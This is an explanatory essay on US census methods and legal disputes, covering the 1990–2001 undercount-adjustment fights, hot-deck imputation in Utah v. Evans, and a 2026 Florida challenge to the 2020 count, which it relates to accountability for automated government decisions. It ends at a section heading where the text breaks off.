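# What census disputes teach about accountability for automated government decisions

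## How a census is produced and how automated decisions differ

A census is an official count of everyone living in a country on a given date. The United States has held one every ten years since 1790. The goal in 2020 was to count every resident "once, only once, and in the right location", according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). No country can do this by counting alone. The Census Bureau, the federal agency in charge, also has to estimate how many people live at addresses where nobody answered, decide whether to adjust its totals for people it missed, and alter or withhold some tables so that nobody can use them to work out a neighbour's answers. States, cities, politicians and statisticians have fought over all of these choices, in and out of court.

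An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person or group. It can be anything from a fixed rule to a model learned from data. Australia used one to claim debts from people who had received benefits, England used one to set exam grades in 2020, and Dutch and French authorities have used others to score people's risk of fraud. For these systems, as for a census, accountability is an official body's duty to explain and justify its actions to someone who can impose consequences. Contestation is how those affected challenge a decision, as when someone appeals a benefit debt, or the method behind it, as when a state sues over how the Bureau fills gaps in its count.

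People were arguing about the census long before automated decision systems existed. Over the course of those arguments, the census has acquired safeguards such as published methods, trial runs on old data, and separate surveys that measure error. Some of these safeguards might make government algorithms easier to challenge and correct, but others may depend on features that only a census has.

### From an address to a table

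Kennel and Cantwell (2021), in *2020 Census*, use an imaginary Elm Street to explain what the Bureau does when it has no usable answer for a household, as at numbers 107 and 111. Suppose that a family of three lives at 107.

The Census Bureau first needs a rule for who "lives" at an address, since a student or a deployed soldier might plausibly belong to two places. It asked for public comment on its 2020 rules and received more than 260 responses, mostly about prisoners and military personnel, according to its *Asking for Input on Counting People in the Right Place in 2020* (2016). It then wrote to every household on its address list and asked for a response online, by phone or on paper. These household responses resolved 65.28 per cent of addresses, according to the Bureau's *Examining Operational Quality Metrics* (2021).

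When a household does not respond to the census, the Census Bureau follows a fixed order of steps, described in *How We Complete the Census When Households or Group Quarters Don't Respond* (2021). A census taker first visits the address. If that visit fails, the Bureau looks for the household in existing government records, such as tax returns or responses to earlier surveys, and counts the household from those if it trusts their quality. If it has no good records, the census taker goes back. After three visits without an answer, the census taker tries a neighbour, landlord or building manager, whose account the Bureau calls a proxy response. If that also fails, the Bureau's last resort is imputation, which means inferring missing data from other data. Count imputation fills in the number of residents by copying from a similar address nearby, and characteristic imputation fills in details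 such as their age and race. Dormitories, nursing homes, prisons and other shared housing, known as group quarters, go through a separate procedure.

The Census Bureau relied heavily on the later steps in 2020. Among occupied households that needed a follow-up visit, a member of the household supplied the count in 55.48 per cent of cases, a proxy in 26.07 per cent and government records in 18.44 per cent. Ten years earlier, household members had supplied 74.88 per cent. The proxy share hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall came from the use of records, which the Bureau had not used in this way before. Imputation settled only 0.93 per cent of all addresses, most of which had been left unresolved by a new operation to remove duplicate people. The Bureau concedes that records, proxies and imputation may be wrong about a given house, but argues that leaving an address blank would count it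 as zero, often where there is evidence that people live there.

Once the Bureau has a count for every address, it adds up the state totals, fills in missing characteristics and prepares the detailed tables. Title 13 of the US Code, a confidentiality law, limits what it may do with the answers. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* reproduces Section 9 of the law. With a few listed exceptions, that section forbids officials to use the information for anything but statistical purposes, to publish anything that would let a reader identify a person's or a business's data, or to let anyone but sworn staff examine individual reports. Section 214 punishes wrongful disclosure with a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

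Leaving out names does not satisfy the second of these rules. If a table for one city block lists a single woman over 85, her neighbours will know that the race and household type shown are hers. The Bureau therefore changes or withholds some statistics so that no individual's answers can leak out, a practice called disclosure avoidance. For 2020 it added random noise to its tables under a mathematical limit called differential privacy. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), written on behalf of data users, describes a June 2026 Department of Commerce order that now allows the Bureau to protect answers only by publishing less detail or withholding figures.

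The state totals appeared on 26 April 2021 and the detailed file for drawing districts on 12 August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026).

The rules for counting the family on Elm Street may be different in 2030. In September, the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a regulation that would rewrite the residence criteria and restrict demographic questions. Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* that it would exclude unauthorised immigrants and others without a green card from the numbers used for congressional districts, drop the questions on race and ethnicity, and rely more on government records to decide who is counted.

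### What the totals decide

The state totals determine apportionment, the division of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and therefore each state's number of votes in the Electoral College. After the 2020 count, seven seats moved among 13 states (Census Bureau, 2021). Texas gained two, five states gained one each, and seven states lost one each. The counts for individual blocks are then used to draw congressional, state legislative and other districts.

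The count also affects federal funding, though less directly. The Census Bureau's *The Currency of Our Data* (2023) identifies 353 programmes that used census data in whole or in part, with more than $2.8 trillion in funding in fiscal year 2021, including over $700 billion in pandemic spending. *Census Matters*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), includes only programmes that use the data to direct money to particular places, and finds 371 of them, with $2.24 trillion in fiscal year 2023. Neither figure measures how much money would move if the count were wrong. Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public health insurance programmes, make up $1.65 trillion of POGO's total. Some programmes use census figures only to decide whether an area counts as rural, so an error matters only near the threshold. Others use the figures in a formula, as the main federal grant for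 schools does with the number of poor children, so any error shifts money between places. POGO considers the loss per uncounted person impossible to calculate, which makes it hard for a city to prove how much a miscount has cost it.

### How a few thousand people move a House seat

Apportionment is the one use of the census where anyone can trace the effect of a miscount exactly. Each state gets one seat under the Constitution. The other 385 go to the highest entries in a ranked list of "priority values", following the steps in the Census Bureau's *How Apportionment is Calculated* (2021). A state's priority value for its nth seat is

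V = P / √(n(n−1))

where P is its apportionment population, meaning its residents plus a small overseas population. The divisor is the geometric mean of the seats the state has and the seats it would have after gaining one. Equivalently, V is the geometric mean of the state's people per representative before and after the gain, so a high value marks a state with crowded districts.

Suppose one seat in Congress is left to assign. State A has 1,500,000 people and is seeking its third seat, and state B has 870,000 and is seeking its second. A's priority value is 1,500,000/√6, or 612,372. B's is 870,000/√2, or 615,183, so B gets the seat. A would have needed about 1,506,900 people (870,000 × √3) to overtake B, so it missed the seat by about 6,900 residents, less than half of one per cent of its population.

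The formula, the method of equal proportions, is designed to minimize the percentage difference in people per representative. If B gets the seat, A has 750,000 people per representative and B has 435,000, a ratio of 1.72. If A gets it, the figures are 500,000 and 870,000, a ratio of 1.74. The two outcomes are nearly equal by this measure, and another respectable formula, the method of major fractions, gives the seat to A. It rounds a state's share up when the fractional part reaches one half, which is equivalent to dividing the state's population by n − ½ to rank its claim to an nth seat. A then scores 600,000 and B scores 580,000.

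Congress was stuck on that choice for a decade, according to an essay by the historian Dan Bouk and the ethnographer danah boyd for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The economist Walter Willcox had studied how Congress divided up seats in the past. He based the method of major fractions on that practice and wanted an official to apply it automatically after each census. Bouk and boyd liken his scheme to an expert system, software that reproduces a specialist's reasoning as rules. Edward Huntington, an engineer, insisted that equal proportions was the only mathematically sound method. He calculated that, on the 1920 count, it would have taken seats from New York, North Carolina and Virginia and given them to New Mexico, Rhode Island and Vermont. Politicians whose states stood to lose seats under either method used the dispute as a reason to wait, and the House went without a new apportionment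 for the rest of the 1920s. Congress made the procedure automatic in the law for the 1930 census and adopted Huntington's method in 1941.

Apportionment today is therefore an automated decision about groups, and it is unusually easy to check. For 2020, Bureau staff from different areas wrote separate programs in four kinds of software, and other staff compared the results. Any outsider with the 50 state totals can repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet, but it is much harder to repeat the work on Elm Street that produced those totals.

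The margins in 2020 were thin for some states. The American Redistricting Project lists Minnesota's eighth seat as the last awarded, with a priority value of 762,998, and New York's 27th as the next in line. Montana's second seat had a value of 767,499 and California's 52nd had 768,517. Although these two values are close, they correspond to very different population margins. Montana's second seat would have tied with Minnesota's eighth if Montana had had about 6,400 fewer residents, while California would have had to lose about 284,000 for its 52nd seat to do so.

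### Errors in a total and errors about a person

If the Bureau imputes four people to 107 Elm, where three live, and one person to 111 Elm, where two live, both entries are wrong but the total for the street is right. A statistical agency can therefore defend a method that it knows will misdescribe particular houses. A slight bias, however, can distort a total more than large random errors do. If errors at 10,000 addresses are independent, typically about one person in size, and as likely to be too high as too low, the total will be off by about 100. If the same errors are too low by an average of a tenth of a person, the total will be about 1,000 short.

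An undercount is the amount by which a census falls short of the true population, and a differential undercount falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The Bureau looks for both with a post-enumeration survey, a separate sample survey taken after the census to estimate how many people it missed or counted wrongly. The net error in the national total can be very small. Kennel and Cantwell cite an estimate of 0.01 per cent for 2010. The 2020 survey tallied 10.9 million records, 3.4 per cent of the count, in which the Bureau had imputed every characteristic of the person. The Bureau nevertheless reported, in a document that the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quotes, that these records had "very little impact" on its estimates of net error.

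However, errors that cancel out across the country need not cancel out within a state. The 2020 survey found statistically significant errors in 14 states, listed by POGO, ranging from an undercount of 5.04 per cent in Arkansas to an overcount of 6.79 per cent in Hawaii. Even the smallest significant undercount, 1.92 per cent in Texas, was about four times as large, relative to population, as the shortfall that caused state A to lose its seat.

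Errors in automated decisions about individuals do not cancel out in this way. An agency that overcharges one benefit recipient by $1,000 and undercharges another by the same amount has the right total but has made two wrong decisions. The overcharged recipient has a claim to correction, however well the system performs on average. The family at 107 Elm is not in that position, because Title 13 bars the Bureau from telling the tax authorities about the fourth resident it wrongly counted there. The mistake can affect the family only through totals it shares with its neighbours. A debt-claiming system, however, gathers information about people in order to act on each of them.

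The difference also affects who can object. A miscount injures states and cities, which have lawyers and statisticians, but the harm to any one resident is small and hard to prove. That matters in US federal courts, where a plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone wrongly assigned a debt by an automated system can easily show the injury. They are more likely to struggle to find out how the software calculated the debt, working alone and with a payment deadline.

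A census safeguard will carry over to automated decisions only if the conditions that make it work also hold there. A post-enumeration survey works because statisticians can measure the same population twice. A fraud-risk score has no ready equivalent, because an agency may learn whether fraud occurred only in the cases it chooses to investigate. Fixing a formula before the count prevents officials from picking the one that favours their side. This protects against manipulation, but it helps much less if the formula is wrong about a particular person.

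## The attempt to correct the US undercount, 1990 to 2001

In 1940 the census missed an estimated 5.4 per cent of the population, including 8.4 per cent of Black residents and 5.0 per cent of white residents. By 1980 the overall undercount had fallen to 1.2 per cent, but for Black residents it was still 4.9 per cent, according to the Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996). Better counting had reduced the total error without closing the racial gap. New York and other cities wanted the Census Bureau to estimate how many people it had missed and add them to the count. The Bureau designed large surveys to make this possible after the 1990 and 2000 censuses, but both times the official numbers stayed unadjusted.

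### Estimating the people nobody counted

The surveys relied on dual-system estimation, a method that biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose the census counts 900 people in an area. A separate team of interviewers then visits the area and lists 500 people. Bureau staff compare the lists and find 450 of those 500 in the census, so the census caught 90 per cent of the people in the survey. If it caught the same share of everyone else, then 900 is 90 per cent of the population:

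population = census count × survey count / matches = 900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000

The census therefore missed 100 people. The survey in this example missed half the residents, but this does not bias the estimate as long as the people it found were no more likely than their neighbours to be in the census.

The estimate is very sensitive to the number of matches. Suppose staff overlook nine of the 450, perhaps because of a misspelt name or a wrong flat number. The estimate becomes 900 × 500 / 441, or about 1,020, so a 2 per cent error in matching raises the undercount by a fifth, from 100 to 120. Congress's audit office, the GAO, identified this risk in the Bureau's 1988 trial run. The GAO's *1990 Census Adjustment* (1991) describes the matching as extremely difficult and warns that a small percentage of errors could significantly distort the result.

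Mistakes in the census itself cause a similar problem. If 20 of the 900 census entries are duplicates, the formula should use 880, and the estimate falls to 978. The Bureau therefore also checks a sample of census records to see how many are correct. Any duplicates it misses make the undercount look larger than it is.

The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that. A man who avoids census takers because he fears the authorities will probably avoid the survey as well. Suppose 1,000 people live in the area and the census counts 900. The survey reaches half of those 900, which gives 450 matches, but only 30 of the 100 whom the census missed. The survey has listed 480 people, so the estimate is 900 × 480 / 450 = 960, which is 40 too low. Statisticians call this correlation bias. It lowers the estimate, while missed matches and unnoticed duplicates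 raise it, so a plausible total can contain large errors of both kinds. An article from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB, 2000) cites an estimate by the statisticians Kenneth Wachter and David Freedman that 3 million people escaped both the census and the survey in 1990.

A survey also cannot visit every town, so the Bureau has to use results from the places it sampled to estimate the undercount in the places it did not. It sorts people into groups called post-strata, defined by region, age, sex, race and whether they own or rent their home. One group in 1990 was Black women in their twenties who owned a home in Detroit or Chicago. The Bureau estimates an undercount for each group and applies it wherever members of the group live. If the census counted 95 per cent of a group, every 95 members counted in a town are adjusted to 100. This method, called synthetic estimation, assumes that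 everyone in a group is equally easy to count, which will be wrong in a town where the address list was unusually bad.

The Bureau's one independent check is demographic analysis, which does not depend on households responding. It estimates the national population from records of births, deaths, legal immigration and Medicare enrolment, together with estimates of emigration and undocumented immigration. In 1990 and 2000, however, it could distinguish only Black from non-Black residents, and it could not show which towns had been undercounted.

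### Mosbacher's refusal in 1991

The 1990 survey first estimated the net undercount at 2.1 per cent, or about 5.3 million people. Demographic analysis gave a similar figure of 1.8 per cent, or 4.7 million, according to GAO's *1990 Census* (1991). The Bureau later corrected the survey estimate to 1.6 per cent, or 4.0 million. The corrected survey still showed net undercounts of 4.6 per cent for Black residents and 5.0 per cent for Hispanic residents, compared with 0.7 per cent for non-Hispanic whites. Renters had an undercount of 4.5 per cent and homeowners almost none.

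In 1987 the Bureau's director decided to adjust the 1990 count, but the Department of Commerce, which the Bureau is part of, overruled the decision within months. Several plaintiffs sued, and the Secretary of Commerce agreed to reconsider. Before Secretary Robert Mosbacher made his choice, it was public knowledge which states would gain or lose from an adjustment. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in June that the adjusted figures would give California and Arizona a House seat each and take one each from Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In July the Bureau recommended adjustment, and Mosbacher refused.

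Mosbacher's main argument was that the census exists to divide political power, so the proportions of people in different places matter more than the national total. The Supreme Court later gave the example of a Bureau that knew it had missed exactly 10 million people and added them all to one state. The national total would be right, but the distribution would probably be much worse. Mosbacher accepted that the true population was probably higher than the census count. He was not convinced that the survey could show which states and cities the missing people belonged in, and he noted that the adjusted figures became less reliable as the areas got smaller. He also feared political tampering, because small changes in the method could move House seats, and officials could work out which seats would move before they chose a method. He thought that mayors and governors would put less effort into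 the count if they expected a correction afterwards.

Critics doubted that the decision was free of politics. New York's mayor, David Dinkins, called it "statistical grand larceny", according to the Deseret News article *Mosbacher defends census decision*. The article put the federal money distributed by population at $59 billion a year.

Statisticians were divided over whether to adjust the census. The Bureau supported its recommendation with a loss function analysis, which compares the total likely error in the census with that in the adjusted figures. *Adjusting the U.S. Census of 1990* (1994) argues that this comparison rested on unreasonable assumptions and that more realistic ones favoured the census. It adds that a rough correction can improve a count that is badly short, but if the count is nearly right, the errors in the correction may be larger than the error it is meant to remove.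 Breiman, in *The 1991 Census Adjustment*, thought the debate had focused too much on the model and too little on the data, and went through more than a thousand pages of the Bureau's own evaluations of the survey. The statistician Stephen Fienberg was among the leading defenders of adjustment. The director of the Census Bureau recommended it but told Mosbacher that the best statisticians could reasonably disagree. Two senior economic officials in the Department of Commerce opposed it.

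### A coding error and a House seat

Several months after the refusal, the Bureau discovered a coding error in the computer processing of the adjusted figures. The error had added about a million people to the estimated undercount and accounted for most of its later revision from 5.3 million to 4.0 million. To opponents of adjustment, the government had narrowly avoided a mistake. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Counting on the Census* argues that public confidence would have suffered if the government had adopted the adjusted figures and then had to retract them a year later.

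Opponents also came to believe that the error would have cost Pennsylvania a House seat and given it to Arizona. The Justice Department suggested this to the Supreme Court in 1995, Wachter and Freedman repeated it to Congress in 1996, and the chairman of the House census subcommittee used it in 1998 to argue against sampling in the next census. In *History, Myth Making and Statistics*, Fienberg and the historian Margo Anderson ran the apportionment formula on the adjusted figures with and without the error. They found that the adjustment moved the same two seats either way, from Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to California and Arizona.

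The Justice Department had apparently used the wrong data. In July 1992 the Bureau produced another set of adjusted figures for its population estimates later in the decade, cutting the number of post-strata, the groups into which it sorted people, from 1,392 to 357. With those figures, only one seat would have moved, from Wisconsin to California. This defensible change in grouping would therefore have decided whether Arizona gained a seat, even though a mistake of a million people had not changed the distribution of House seats.

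This partly supports Mosbacher's worry about tampering, because nobody can say that 1,392 is the right number of groups and 357 the wrong one. Anderson and Fienberg, who favoured adjustment, concluded that politicians and statisticians should agree on the rules before the census and then stick to them. The facts about the seat no longer seem to be in dispute. *Why Is There Still a Controversy About Adjusting the Census for Undercount?* (2002) lists them among the points on which Anderson and Fienberg appear to agree with Brunell, a critic of adjustment.

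### What the Supreme Court decided

The plaintiffs went back to court after Mosbacher's decision and lost at trial. A federal appeals court then sided with them, holding that the refusal affected the right to an equal vote and fell more heavily on minorities, so the government had to prove that refusing was essential to some legitimate aim. In 1996 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The Constitution gives Congress almost unlimited discretion over how to conduct the census, and Congress had passed that discretion on to the Secretary. His decision therefore needed only a "reasonable relationship" to the task of counting the population for apportionment. Stricter review on grounds of race would have required proof of intentional discrimination, which the plaintiffs had not alleged.

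The plaintiffs had pointed out that Mosbacher admitted he was not a statistician and had overruled the head of his own statistical agency. The Court replied that it deferred to him because Congress had given him the decision, not because the decision was technical. Since experts differed, the agreement of some of his advisers was enough. Under this ruling, challengers can lose even when the Bureau's director agrees with them.

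The Bureau planned to use sampling in the 2000 census. It would visit only enough of the households that did not return a form to have data from at least 90 per cent of homes in each neighbourhood, and it would estimate the rest. In a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes where 800 replied, census takers would visit 100 of the other 200. The Bureau would then survey 750,000 homes and use dual-system estimation to correct the result. Republicans in Congress objected that the plan invited manipulation in favour of Democrats. President Clinton vetoed a ban on sampling, but he and Congress agreed on a law that let anyone harmed by the plan sue before the census began.

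One plaintiff in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999) lived in Indiana. His expert used the Bureau's published data on past error rates to project each state's population under the old and new methods, and concluded that Indiana would almost certainly lose a seat under the new one. The government's experts criticised the projection but offered no alternative, and the Supreme Court accepted the lost seat as an injury that gave him standing. Five justices then held that the Census Act prohibits sampling to determine the population for apportionment. The Act tells the Secretary to use sampling where feasible "except for" apportionment. The government read those words as leaving the choice open, but the majority pointed to two centuries of census laws that had never allowed sampling for apportionment. Justice Breyer would have permitted sampling to supplement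 a traditional count but not to replace part of it, a distinction the majority did not find in the law.

The Court did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids sampling. The Congressional Research Service's *Census 2000* points out that the Court also did not prohibit using adjusted figures to draw districts within states. The Bureau went back to visiting every household that had not replied, and it kept a smaller survey, the Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation, for possible use in the redistricting data.

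### Rules written before the results

For 2000 the Bureau tried to answer the objection that officials could choose a method after seeing whom it helped. In June 2000, before it had any survey results, it published in the Federal Register (2000) how it would decide whether to correct the count. It would consider whether the census and survey had run properly, whether the survey's undercount was consistent with past censuses and demographic analysis, and how the two sets of figures compared on statistical measures of quality. This is called pre-specification, which means fixing and publishing a method before anyone knows whom its results will favour.

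A committee of twelve senior Bureau officials met more than 45 times to apply these criteria. It kept minutes of all but its last deliberations and released the analyses behind its report. An October 2000 rule gave the final decision to the Bureau's director, but in February 2001, a few weeks into the Bush administration, the Department of Commerce returned it to the Secretary.

The committee reported on 1 March 2001, a month before the legal deadline for sending the states their redistricting data. The Census Bureau's *Report of Tabulations of Population to States and Localities* (2001) contains its reasoning. The census and survey had both gone well. The survey showed a net undercount of 1.18 per cent, or about 3.3 million people. The rate was 2.17 per cent for Black residents, 2.85 per cent for Hispanic residents and 0.67 per cent for non-Hispanic whites. Under assumptions that the committee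 thought reasonable, adjustment made the figures more accurate for states, congressional districts and counties overall, but less accurate for counties with fewer than 100,000 people.

Demographic analysis, however, indicated that the census had counted 1.8 million people too many. Even when analysts doubled their estimate of net undocumented immigration during the 1990s, they got an undercount of only 0.9 million. The committee saw three possible explanations: the 1990 census and both checks on it had all been far too low, demographic analysis had missed some of the growth since then, or the adjusted figures for 2000 were too high. The committee could not tell which was right before the deadline, so it recommended the unadjusted data, while saying that further research would probably favour adjustment.

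By October 2001, the Census Bureau's research had found that the survey had failed to detect many cases in which the census counted someone twice. Later work put the number of duplicates at 5.8 million, which *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for the U.S. Census 2000* calls the biggest surprise of the exercise. The final revision, in March 2003, changed the estimate from an undercount of 3.3 million to a net overcount of 1.3 million.

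The Census Bureau published the steps between the two figures, and they correspond closely to the formula's weaknesses. Removing duplicates from the sample of census records lowered the estimated undercount by 2.8 million, and removing other wrong entries lowered it by 2.4 million. Both corrections reduce the 900 in the example above. The survey had also listed some people at addresses where they did not live, which made them look like residents the census had missed. Correcting for them lowered the estimate by another 1.1 million, leaving a net overcount of 3.0 million. The Bureau then added 1.7 million adult men to allow for correlation bias, because demographic records implied more men per woman than the survey had found.

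That last step nearly triples the racial gap. Before it, the figures showed a net overcount of 0.53 per cent for Black residents, and after it, an undercount of 1.84 per cent. White residents were overcounted in both versions, by about 1.5 per cent before the step and 1.13 per cent after it, so there was a gap even before the step.

### Whether the government was right to refuse

An adjustment in 2001 would have added roughly 3.3 million people to a national count that, according to the 2003 figures, was already 1.3 million too high. This is the best evidence for the view that caution prevented a serious mistake.

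The results by race are less reassuring. The unadjusted census undercounted Black residents by 628,000, or 1.84 per cent, and overcounted non-Hispanic whites by 2.15 million, or 1.13 per cent, a gap of about 3 percentage points. The adjustment would have added 741,000 Black residents and 1.3 million non-Hispanic whites. Both groups would then have been overcounted, by 0.3 and 1.8 per cent, and the gap would have been about 1.5 points. The adjusted census would have counted the nation as a whole less accurately but would have come closer to Black Americans' true share of the population. Those who say that the government left a known disparity uncorrected therefore have a case even after the revision. The survey and demographic analysis had disagreed about the total in March 2001, but both had found the disparity.

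Representation, however, depends on where people live. To correct it, the Bureau needed to know how many people to add in each state and town, but it never got figures it trusted. The Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003) rejected using the revised survey to correct the yearly population estimates, which help to distribute about $200 billion a year, even though there was no deadline like that of 2001. The Bureau was unsure how to spread the correction for correlation bias across groups. If Hispanic residents had been as likely as Black residents to be missed by both the census and the survey, their undercount would have been 3.17 per cent rather than 0.71. The revised figures also showed large overcounts in some small places, which the Bureau found hard to believe. They showed no significant undercount of children under 10, while demographic analysis, which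 relies on good birth records for that age group, showed one of 2.56 per cent.

Setting the criteria in advance was only part of the reason the Bureau avoided the mistake. The published criteria had no thresholds, and most of the evidence favoured adjustment, so the committee still had to use its judgement. But the Bureau had named demographic analysis as a test before it knew the answer, which made an awkward result much harder to dismiss. The test was useful even though it was inaccurate, because it did not share the survey's failure to spot duplicates. Its estimate of the census's error was later revised from an overcount of 1.8 million people to an undercount of about 0.3 million, so the original figure had been wrong by some 2 million.

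In both 1991 and 2001, the rules also kept the unadjusted count unless someone could show that the adjusted one was better, although nobody had to show that the unadjusted count was accurate. This is a reasonable way to protect a census from manipulation, but it means that the groups with the highest undercounts lose whenever the evidence is unclear. The case for refusing to adjust is weaker for 1991 than for 2001. The coding error made up only part of the original undercount estimate, and the corrected survey still showed 4.0 million people missing and a 3.9-point gap in undercount rates between Black and non-Hispanic white residents.

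### The undercount in 2020

The Bureau still runs a post-enumeration survey and publishes the results. For 2020, the Census Bureau (2022) estimated a net undercount of 0.24 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25, so the national total may have been exactly right even though the counts for groups within it were wrong.

| Net undercount, per cent | 1990 | 2000, first estimate | 2000, revised | 2020 |
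|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.61 | 1.18 | −0.49 | 0.24 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 0.68 | 0.67 | −1.13 | −1.64 |
| Black | 4.57 | 2.17 | 1.84 | 3.30 |
| Hispanic | 4.99 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 4.99 |
| American Indian, on reservations | 12.22 | 4.74 | −0.88 | 5.64 |

A minus sign means an overcount. The revised 2000 figures for Hispanic residents and reservations are not statistically different from zero. The Bureau has changed its racial categories and methods since 1990, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the gap between Black and white residents appears in every column. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* also lists young children, renters and men aged 18 to 49 among the groups the census has persistently undercounted since 1990.

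The state results came out in May 2022, more than a year after the Bureau had announced the apportionment, and the 1999 ruling would have barred their use in it anyway. Florida had an estimated undercount of 3.48 per cent. Roll Call's *Census misses may have cost Florida and Texas in redistricting* (2022) reports that the estimated shortfalls in Florida and Texas were far larger than the margin for a House seat, although the estimates are uncertain. Rhode Island kept its second seat by 19,000 people and had an estimated overcount of about 5 per cent, or more than 50,000 people. New York lost its 27th seat to Minnesota by 89 people, and both states had estimated overcounts of about 3.5 per cent.

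## Filling in missing people: Utah v. Evans and the challenge to the 2020 census

The surveys of 1990 and 2000 searched for people whom the census had missed entirely. Imputation fills a different gap, where the Census Bureau knows about an address but has no usable answer from it. The Bureau has used imputation in every census since 1960, and the people it adds count towards seats in the House. In 2000 these added people determined which of two states got the last seat, and the Supreme Court approved the method, with conditions, in *Utah v. Evans* (2002). After the pandemic disrupted much of the fieldwork for the 2020 census, a group of Florida Republicans argued that the Bureau had broken those conditions. A federal court dismissed their case twice in 2026 without deciding whether they were right.

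### Copying from a neighbour

Statisticians call the method hot-deck imputation. The deck was originally a stack of punched cards, called "hot" because the cards came from the current survey and not an older one. In 2000 the Bureau's computers looked for a "donor" for each unresolved address, meaning the nearest address of the same type, such as a house or a flat, that also had not mailed back its form but that census takers had later resolved. The computer then copied the missing information from the donor.

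Suppose nobody answers the door at 107 Elm Street, a detached house, and no record or neighbour reveals how many people live there. The Census Bureau fills the gap with the count from a similar household nearby, called the donor. The family at 105 cannot be the donor because it posted its form back, and households that reply promptly may differ from those that do not. Number 109 is unsuitable because it is a flat above a shop. The nearest suitable donor is the house at 115, which did not return its form but where a census taker eventually found four people. The Bureau therefore records four people at 107, although three live there.

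In 2000, the Bureau used the method to fill three kinds of gap. At some addresses, such as 107, it knew the house was occupied but not how many people lived there, so the donor had to be an occupied house. At others, it knew a home existed but not whether anyone lived there, so the donor could also be a vacant home, which gave a count of zero. Sometimes the Bureau was unsure whether the address existed at all, perhaps because an owner had combined two flats. The donor could then also be an entry on the address list that had turned out not to be a home.

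The accuracy of the total depends on how closely the unresolved addresses resemble their donors. Suppose there are 100 unresolved houses, and that 20 per cent of the possible donors are vacant and the rest have an average of 2.5 residents. Copying will give about 20 empty houses and 200 people in the other 80. That count will be too high if nobody answered because more of the unresolved houses were vacant, and too low if nobody answered because large families were hiding from their landlord.

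### The seat that Utah lost

Imputation added about 1.2 million people to the 2000 census, or 0.4 per cent of the population. It raised North Carolina's population by about 0.4 per cent but Utah's by only about 0.2 per cent, and the two states were competing for the last House seat. The apportionment formula gave North Carolina a score of 645,931 for a 13th seat and Utah a score of 645,684 for a fourth. North Carolina's lead was less than 0.04 per cent, about a fifth of the extra 0.2 per cent it had gained from imputation. Utah would have won the seat with 856 more residents, or if the Bureau had imputed nobody in either state.

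Utah sued, arguing that imputation was a form of sampling, which the 1999 ruling had barred for apportionment. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, disagreed, using the example of a librarian who wants to know how many books a library owns. The librarian would be sampling if she counted the books on every tenth shelf and multiplied by ten, but not if she tried to count every book and, on finding a gap on a shelf, used the neighbouring books to estimate how many would fill it. The Bureau had likewise tried to reach every household and was filling in the individual gaps that remained, rather than choosing a part of the population to represent the whole.

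Utah also relied on the Constitution, which requires an "actual Enumeration" every ten years. The majority read "actual" as distinguishing this count from the guess the framers had used to give each state a provisional number of seats before the first census. In that reading, the word did not dictate a counting method, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. The majority also saw a strong constitutional interest in accuracy, and recording zero people for a house where people probably live would make the count less accurate.

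The majority held that the Bureau had stayed within constitutional limits in this instance, but it did not approve every possible use of imputation. It reasoned that the Bureau had made every effort to reach each household and had used inference, not sampling, for only a tiny percentage of the population. In its view, the alternative was a far less accurate count, and manipulation was highly unlikely in those circumstances. The Court also noted that it was not dealing with a census that used statistical methods as a substitute for trying to reach people.

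Four justices dissented, on three different grounds. Justice O'Connor thought that imputation was a form of sampling, since the Bureau used information about some households to estimate others, and that the Census Act therefore prohibited it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Kennedy, argued that imputation was unconstitutional because the framers knew about methods of estimating a population and had deliberately chosen the harder task of counting. Justice Scalia would have dismissed the case because a court could not guarantee Utah a remedy.

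The majority's conditions are sensible but not very precise. The majority gave no figure for a "tiny" percentage or for how many visits amount to every effort. Its conditions also address how many people the method adds, but not whether adding them changes the result. A method that adds 0.4 per cent to the population can still decide a seat in a close contest, as it did here.

### Empty dormitories in 2020

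In February 2020, Bureau staff began contacting dormitories, nursing homes, prisons and other group quarters to prepare for the count. They asked each facility for its maximum population and the number of residents it expected during the count. Many of the buildings emptied after the pandemic began. The Bureau had planned to finish counting group quarters by 5 June, but the in-person work ran from 1 July to 26 August. During that work, the Bureau discovered that it had no population figure for about 5,500 occupied facilities, or 2 per cent of the national total, according to a government court filing, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

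An empty dormitory could still count as "occupied" because, under the Bureau's residence rules, a student who lives there for most of the year is a resident even if the university has sent everyone home. Copying the count from the nearest similar building would have been risky, since one dormitory may have 20 students and the next 600. The Bureau instead used what it considered the best information available about each facility. This added 169,000 people to the national count, an average of about 31 per facility.

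Florida received 16,500 of them, the second-highest number of any state, which made it an odd place for a lawsuit against the procedure. In September 2025, two Republican groups in the state and their presidents sued the Secretary of Commerce and the acting director of the Census Bureau. Congressman Byron Donalds joined them in November. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), the plaintiffs challenged the imputation of people in group quarters and the noise the Bureau had added to its tables to protect privacy. They said these methods had deprived Florida of a seat in Congress.

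The Trump administration defended the 2020 count, which the Bureau had carried out during the president's first term. Its lawyers pointed out that imputation in group quarters could only have helped Florida. It raised the state's population by 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for the country as a whole, so Florida gained relative to the country as well as in absolute terms. The claim that imputation had hurt Florida was hard to sustain because it could easily be checked against the Bureau's published number of imputed people in each state.

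### A right to sue over statistical methods

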